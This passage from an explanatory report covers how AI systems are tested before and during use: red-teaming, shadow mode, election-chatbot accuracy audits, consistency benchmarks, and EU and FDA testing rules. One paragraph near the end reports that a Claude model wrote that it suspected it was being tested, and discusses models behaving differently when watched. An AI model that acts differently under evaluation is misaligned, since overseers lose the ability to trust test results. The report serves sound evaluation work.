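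Researchers can reduce the risk to participants by starting with people who know they are looking for faults. Before caregivers used THIA, a health-information assistant for research studies, five staff at the research organisation NORC tried to make it fail (NORC, *THIA Red-Teaming Summary*, 2026). Researchers can also run a system in shadow mode, without showing users its output, as Penda did. This reveals wrong advice safely, but not how people would respond to it. To learn that, researchers eventually have to let people use the system, with informed consent and someone ready to step in.

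If a company skips a realistic trial before release, its first customers face the same risk as trial participants would have, without having agreed to take part in a test. A trial is therefore most justified when a mistake could do serious, irreversible harm. For a low-risk product such as a spoiler-free TV guide, a developer could reasonably settle for a few usability sessions and a staged release.

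### Testing the product that people use

A test with realistic questions can still examine the wrong product. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

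Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that part of the nonprofit's test had used the company's developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). Companies use this interface to build Claude into their own software, so it may not include everything in Anthropic's app. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web.

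That reply considerably weakens Anthropic's objection, but settling such a dispute requires asking both versions the same questions on the same day and publishing both error rates. The results from the developer interface would still be useful, because a voter may use another company's app built on Claude, and that app may have no election safeguards.

The same dispute arose in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that testers put election questions to several models through developer interfaces and rated about half the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 invented a service for voting by text message. Meta responded that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections, the Las Vegas Sun reported. Anthropic then announced a pop-up in Claude that would direct people with election questions to a voting website, a safeguard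 that a test of the model alone could not detect.

ChatGPT now differs from its underlying model in a similar way. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (October 2026) announced that ChatGPT included voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials. Evaluators who test the underlying model without that information could underestimate ChatGPT's accuracy. They could also overestimate the accuracy of another app that uses the same model if they judge it by tests of ChatGPT.

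The same product can give different answers to different accounts. States United's *AI and Elections* draws on 402 answers collected in early 2026 from a free ChatGPT account, a private browsing session with Google's AI, and a Google account with a history of reading sceptical material about elections. A useful test report would therefore name the product, version and date, and describe the account and settings, so that others could tell whether the result applies to them.

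These error rates don't measure the share of voters whom chatbots misled, since some people will have checked the answers elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* looks more directly at the effect on users. It describes a study of whether people in the UK used AI for political information and how this affected their knowledge.

### Inconsistent answers and models that notice tests

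A system can also pass a test by giving a good answer once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

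Much of that fall follows from simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about an 89% chance (0.97^4) of getting four answers in a row right. But a single score doesn't show whether a model always fails on the same few questions or occasionally fails on any of them. A developer could exclude questions the model always gets wrong, or warn users about them, but occasional failures on any question could affect anyone.

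Kelly and colleagues' method applies to ordinary use, though their percentages don't, because they chose questions on which a failure would be surprising. Testers of the hospital program could run each record several times, changing the order of the pages or the wording of the doctor's request, and count how often the program leaves out an important detail. Pictures need particular attention because visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. A hospital that scans paper records may see more errors than one with typed records.

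Models may also behave differently if they detect a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published with the model in 2025, describes tests in which the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but it makes good conduct in a test weaker evidence of good conduct in use. Realistic tests may be harder for a model to recognise, and monitoring after release can catch some of the differences between its behaviour in tests and in use.

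### What the law requires

Most of the practices above are voluntary. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of them compulsory for high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

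The Act permits tests in real-world conditions but doesn't generally require them. Article 60 covers tests, outside a regulator's supervised programme, of systems for uses such as recruitment. The developer needs approval from the national authority and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. The test can normally last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Once a high-risk system is released, Article 72 requires its developer to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life.

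Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates. The duties would apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. General chatbots and coding agents usually fall outside the high-risk category, so these duties would not cover most of the failures at Meta, OpenAI or Replit.

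The closest equivalent in the United States is the human-factors testing that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects from medical device manufacturers. This testing examines how people use a device, and the FDA expects it when a mistake in use could cause serious harm. Its guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), recommends that at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses or patients, test the final design by performing the most safety-critical tasks in realistic conditions. With 15 participants, a problem that affects 10% of users has about a 79% chance of appearing at least once.

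FDA guidance isn't legally binding, although a manufacturer that departs from it may have to justify its approach. US law also excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A hospital could therefore buy a program assuming that doctors will check its recommendations, even if no one has tested whether they have time.
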